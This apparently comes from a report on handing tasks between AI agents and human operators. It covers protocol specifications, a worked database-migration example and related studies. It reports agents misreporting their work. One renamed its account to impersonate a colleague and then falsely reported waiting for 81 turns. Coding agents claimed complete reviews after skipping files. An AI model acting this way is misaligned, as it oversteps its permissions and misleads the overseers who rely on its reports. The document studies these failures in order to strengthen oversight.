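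The protocol should also specify what happens when no one responds. AWS recommends that when one agent waits too long for another, the system should automatically reassign the task, notify a person or do both, because otherwise the delay lasts until someone notices. Similarly, a request to an operator can go to a second person if the first doesn't answer within a few minutes. If the request concerns an irreversible action, the agent must treat the lack of an answer as a refusal.

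When agents resume after a pause, they often repeat an action whose result never arrived, and they do this badly. Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks that measure the problem. In 56 to 74 percent of LIMBO episodes, leading models duplicated a write that was still in progress or had arrived twice. Attaching an idempotency key to every write cut the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 percent. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53 percent of trials.

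Idempotency keys are harder to use with agents than with ordinary programs, because a language model writes the request again on each retry and may change the wording. If the key comes from the text of the request, the service treats a reworded retry as a new request. The harness should therefore create the key from the operation, such as "migration, customer 4711", and store it before the agent sends anything.

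Returning an agent to a checkpoint often doesn't fix the problem. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would start again with the same fault. In the other 4, the error had already spread to the agents' shared information.

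The figure of 35 is probably too high for agents that change outside systems, since the runs in the study did hardly anything outside their test environments. The paper illustrates the difference with a separate example, in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's state would not undo the renaming, and the restored agent would be less likely to fix it because it would have no record of it.

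A list of the changes an agent makes to outside systems should be stored where a rollback can't erase it, because a rollback without that list can cause new damage. Wang and colleagues cite tests of five agent frameworks that exposed several such failures, including a payment that went out twice because the restored agent had no record of the first one.

When nobody can undo an action, a compensating action may reduce its effects. A refund can offset a payment, and a second email can correct the first. But the recipient has already read the first email, and if it contained somebody's medical records, a correction won't make them private again. The compensating action can also fail, so it needs its own check. The operator should usually decide whether to compensate at all, since an apology to 6,000 customers may do more harm than a small mistake in a message that most of them ignored.

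Delaying the effect is often better. *Cordon*, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues compare, holds outgoing changes in an outbox and releases them only after a check. An operator who takes over can then delete a wrong email before anyone receives it. However, later steps may depend on the reply to a delayed email. The handoff note must also list the email as waiting, because the agent's trace may record it as sent.

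### What current specifications provide

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent give a task to another. Version 1.0 appeared in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an A2A task has an identifier, a state, a history and the results it has produced. A2A's *Life of a Task* distinguishes interrupted states, after which work can continue, from final ones. A completed, cancelled, rejected or failed task can't restart, so further work needs a new task, which can refer to the old one.

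One of the interrupted states is input-required, which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines as the agent needing more input from the user to proceed. Corti, whose agent platform uses the same states, documents that the agent resumes once the user provides the input. With LangGraph's pause function, too, the agent asks a question and keeps the task. An operator who wants to take over an A2A task can cancel it, do the work, and open a new task for the handback, but the protocol then treats the old task as cancelled, not transferred.

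The other interrupted state, auth-required, comes closer to a transfer of authority. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that an agent can stop mid-task to ask for permission. If it is working for another agent, the request passes up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. A2A doesn't specify what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Entering the state doesn't authorise anything by itself, and an agent cannot assume that permission for one message covers later messages in the same task.

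This mechanism gives the agent authority, but a takeover requires taking authority away from it. While the operator repairs a database, for example, the agent should be unable to write to it. AGNTCY's access system could help, because it checks its policy each time an agent calls a tool, so a new restriction can apply from the next call. It can also make an agent wait while a person sees on their phone which agent is requesting which tool. AGNTCY gives an example of a narrower permission that names the task, action, service and expiry time, but its system doesn't issue such permissions yet. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft internet standard, also starts from the problem that agents need permission mid-task, long after the user launched them.

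An approval also has to cover the exact request the operator saw. Wang and colleagues point out that a request can change between the check and the action. If the operator approves deleting a test volume and the model then writes the command again, the new command might name a different volume.

The Model Context Protocol has a function called elicitation, which lets the server behind a tool ask the user for information. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two ways to ask. The server can send a simple form with text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices, or it can send the user to a web page, which it must do for passwords and payment details. The user can accept, decline or cancel, and closing the window without choosing counts as cancelling. Separating declining from cancelling is useful in any handoff, because someone who closes a window has neither agreed nor refused.

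The form can't contain nested structures, so a full handoff note with a list of actions and their results would have to go into the message text. In the version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client returns the user's answers by repeating the original call with the answers attached. When the user is sent to a web page, "accept" means only that they agreed to open it. The July version removed the separate signal that the user had finished there, and the client now finds out by repeating the call.

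Elicitation is therefore only a way to ask a question. The Model Context Protocol's extension for long tasks defines five statuses: working, input required, completed, cancelled and failed. None of them means that a person is in control, so a program that reads the status while an operator is taking over could reasonably treat the agent as still working.

AWS gives the most detailed advice about what to pass on. Its context package contains a description of the task, the completed work, stored information and the reason for the handoff. AWS advises developers to number versions of the package format so that a receiver can reject an incompatible package. It doesn't list separate fields for limits or for actions whose outcome is unknown, although a developer could put both in the task description. Its guidance doesn't cover handback or how to withdraw the first agent's permissions.

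These specifications supply useful parts of a handoff, such as a pause, a question and a permission request, but none of them transfers an agent's authority to a person and back. A company that wants a complete handoff has to add the rest, mainly through the accounts and access rights of the systems the agent changes.

### The record migration, completed

This section repeats the hypothetical migration, this time with a handoff protocol. An agent is copying 10,000 customer records to a new database in batches of 500. For each batch, the database stores either all 500 records or none. After 12 batches succeed, the agent sends batch 13 at 14:02 and gets no reply.

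At 14:12, a timer in the harness triggers a handoff. The harness stops sending batches but keeps the agent's process and working context. It then writes the following note, taking the facts from its logs and only the suggested next step from the model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Copy all 10,000 customer records to the new database, each exactly once |
| Limits | STOP: nobody may insert records until someone has established what happened to batch 13. The operator on duty can lift this. Reading and counting are safe. Never change the old database. |
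| Reason for handoff | No reply to batch 13 for ten minutes |
| Done | Batches 1 to 12 (records 1 to 6,000), each confirmed by the new database |
| Uncertain | Batch 13 (records 6,001 to 6,500): it may have succeeded, failed or still be on its way |
| Already tried | One attempt, no retry |
| Outside systems changed | Only the customer table in the new database, through the account "migration-agent" |
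| How to reverse | Delete the rows that this account created; staff don't use the new database yet |
| Suggested next step | Close the agent's connection, then count the rows |

The uncertain batch has its own field because the agent would have to misfile it if the only options were finished and unfinished. The limit includes the condition for lifting it, who can lift it and a safe alternative, since handoffs that only mentioned a missing approval often failed to prevent forbidden actions. KC and Budathoki divided the work between program and model in much the same way.

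The operator acknowledges the handoff by writing that they have taken over the migration, that 6,000 records are confirmed and 500 uncertain, and that nobody may insert anything yet. This shows they have read the important part. If they had written that 6,500 records were confirmed, the harness could have flagged the mismatch before anyone acted on it.

Next, the harness removes the agent's write access to the new database but leaves its read access, and the operator closes the agent's connection. These two steps prevent a delayed copy of batch 13 from taking effect after the count.

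The operator counts the rows and finds 6,500, which means batch 13 succeeded and only the reply was lost. Continuing from the agent's last confirmed record would have created 500 duplicates, and the blind restart would have created 6,500.

A matching total can still be misleading. Passi and Singh, who studied a biology laboratory, describe an agent that had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used the speed of one fly instead, and its answer passed the test because that fly happened to move at nearly the average speed. Similarly, 6,500 rows could include some customers twice and omit others. The operator therefore compares the customer numbers in the two databases and finds that they match for the first 6,500 records. The operator then compares the contents of the rows and finds that twelve customers have changed their details in the old database since the agent copied them.

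The operator has to decide whether to finish the job or reverse it. Finishing makes more sense here because the rows are correct apart from the twelve changes. If the agent had put every postcode in the wrong column, the operator could simply delete all 6,500 rows and start again, because nobody uses the new database yet. To finish the job, the operator updates the twelve rows and sets the database to reject duplicate customer numbers. They then copy records 6,501 to 7,000 by hand to check that the connection works again.

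The job is now ready for handback, but the agent's working context is out of date. Its trace ends with 6,000 confirmed records and a batch without a reply, so its natural next step would be to send batch 13 again. The operator's handback note lists what has changed, and the agent has to read these things again before it acts:

- the customer numbers in the new database, which now run to 7,000
- the new rule on duplicates, because an error message may now mean that a record is already there
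- its current limits and permissions
- any records that have changed in the old database since the operator's comparison

The agent answers that it will next insert records 7,001 to 7,500. The operator expected this, so they lift the stop and restore write permission, but only for this table and only until the job is finished. If the agent had proposed to start at 6,001, the operator would have caught the mistake before the agent could write. The new rule would also have blocked the duplicates.

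The agent copies the last 3,000 records and gives up its access. The operator repeats the comparison and finds 10,000 rows, each with a different customer number. The operator then updates any row whose original has changed in the meantime.

The job record shows that the agent inserted 9,500 rows, and that the operator inserted 500, changed twelve rows and added the rule. Because the two used different database accounts, the database can record this automatically. If someone later finds a fault in records 6,501 to 7,000, they will know that the agent didn't cause it. The company also shouldn't count this run as an unaided success when it decides how much supervision the agent needs. Tesla's crash reports show how easily information about who did what gets lost.

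### Delay, wrong notes and operators without authority

The most obvious objection to this protocol is the time it takes. Suppose it adds 15 minutes to each handoff, and cleaning up after a bad restart takes eight hours. The protocol then saves time only if it prevents a clean-up in more than 1 in 32 handoffs. That seems likely for an agent working on a live customer database, but not for one editing a separate copy of some code, where the operator can discard the result and start again. For that kind of work, a short note and a saved log are probably enough. The number of steps a company requires should therefore depend on what the agent can damage, because staff who have to complete all nine every time will learn to click through them without reading.

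The objection that the note may be wrong is harder to answer. Wang and colleagues cite a study of coding agents that were asked to review a set of files. The agents skipped some of the files in 68 percent of runs, and in 80 percent of those runs they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This means that in more than half of all runs, the agent skipped files without disclosing it. A note from such an agent could misinform an operator while making them more confident.

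Taking the facts from logs and checking the outside systems both reduce this risk. An operator can also check the note's claims instead of trusting them. But in the migration, the check worked because the operator could count and compare rows. Legal arguments and negotiations are harder to check, and a fact missing from the note may never come up. For such work, the protocol makes it clear who is responsible but gives little assurance that the work is right.

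The third objection is that operators may have neither the time nor the power to do what the protocol requires. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, that supervision depends on four things: knowing what the system can do, seeing what it does, being able to direct it, and stepping in on time. In their view, companies concentrate on the last because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Without that account, operators may not be able to tell when to pause the agent.

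Their example of the burden on users is a system of five agents that had to find out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour at an ordinary reading speed.

Passi and Singh recommend that companies that build agents let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, offer clear controls for setting limits in advance, and choose what to show according to the task and the user. They recommend that organisations that use agents decide who can stop one, withdraw its access, demand a new run, inspect its trace or challenge a result. These organisations should also make this work part of somebody's job, with time and training for it, and they should secure access to the logs before an incident. Otherwise, the person nearest to the agent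 takes the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

These recommendations rest on fieldwork in one laboratory, interviews and earlier research, and the report doesn't test whether they reduce harm. They still point to a problem that a handoff note can't fix, which is that the person receiving it may lack the access needed to act. The operator in the migration could close a connection, change access rights and add a rule to the database. In many companies, only a database administrator can do that, so the person watching the agent could not have made these changes. The handoff should then go to the administrator, or the company should give the operator those rights before the agent starts. If it can do neither, it should limit the agent to work that can wait until the administrator is available.

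Ryo, a researcher at the laboratory, ran a quick check before trusting an agent's analysis of a fly's walk by plotting the movements of its left and right legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, an earlier step has gone wrong. Someone who knows the work well can often find a test like this, and it is worth writing into the handoff note in advance. However, the plot could still look plausible if an error shifted every label by one video frame.

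### Tests with people and agents together

Researchers have tested some of these steps with people and agents working together. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use professional software, includes two ways for a human expert to help. In one, the expert watches the agent, takes control when it makes a critical error or is about to do something irreversible, corrects the problem and hands control back. In the other, the agent requests a specific action and explains why, the expert carries it out, and the agent continues from the new state of the software.

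This study tests a trigger, a takeover and a handback together, which few others do. But an expert who has watched the whole run hardly needs a handoff note. Handoff is harder when the operator has seen none of the run, as would be true of most people who supervise several agents.

*Human Tool* (2026) describes a controlled study of an agent that can call on a person the way it calls on a program. Participants worked with this agent or one without that option, and the researchers kept the model, interface, other tools and time limit the same. The design can show whether letting an agent ask people for contributions helps, but not how to transfer a task, because the agent remains in charge throughout.

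The Alibaba experiment included thousands of real takeovers, but the workers finished every chat themselves, so it provides no evidence about handing work back to the agent. Some users in Guo and colleagues' recorded web sessions returned tasks to the agent, but the study didn't vary how users returned them.

The middle and end of the protocol therefore have the least direct evidence. None of these studies isolates the effect of a written note, a read-back, removing the agent's write access, or a required re-reading before the agent resumes. The case for those steps still depends on experiments with models alone, procedures from other fields, and accidents in which the step was missing.
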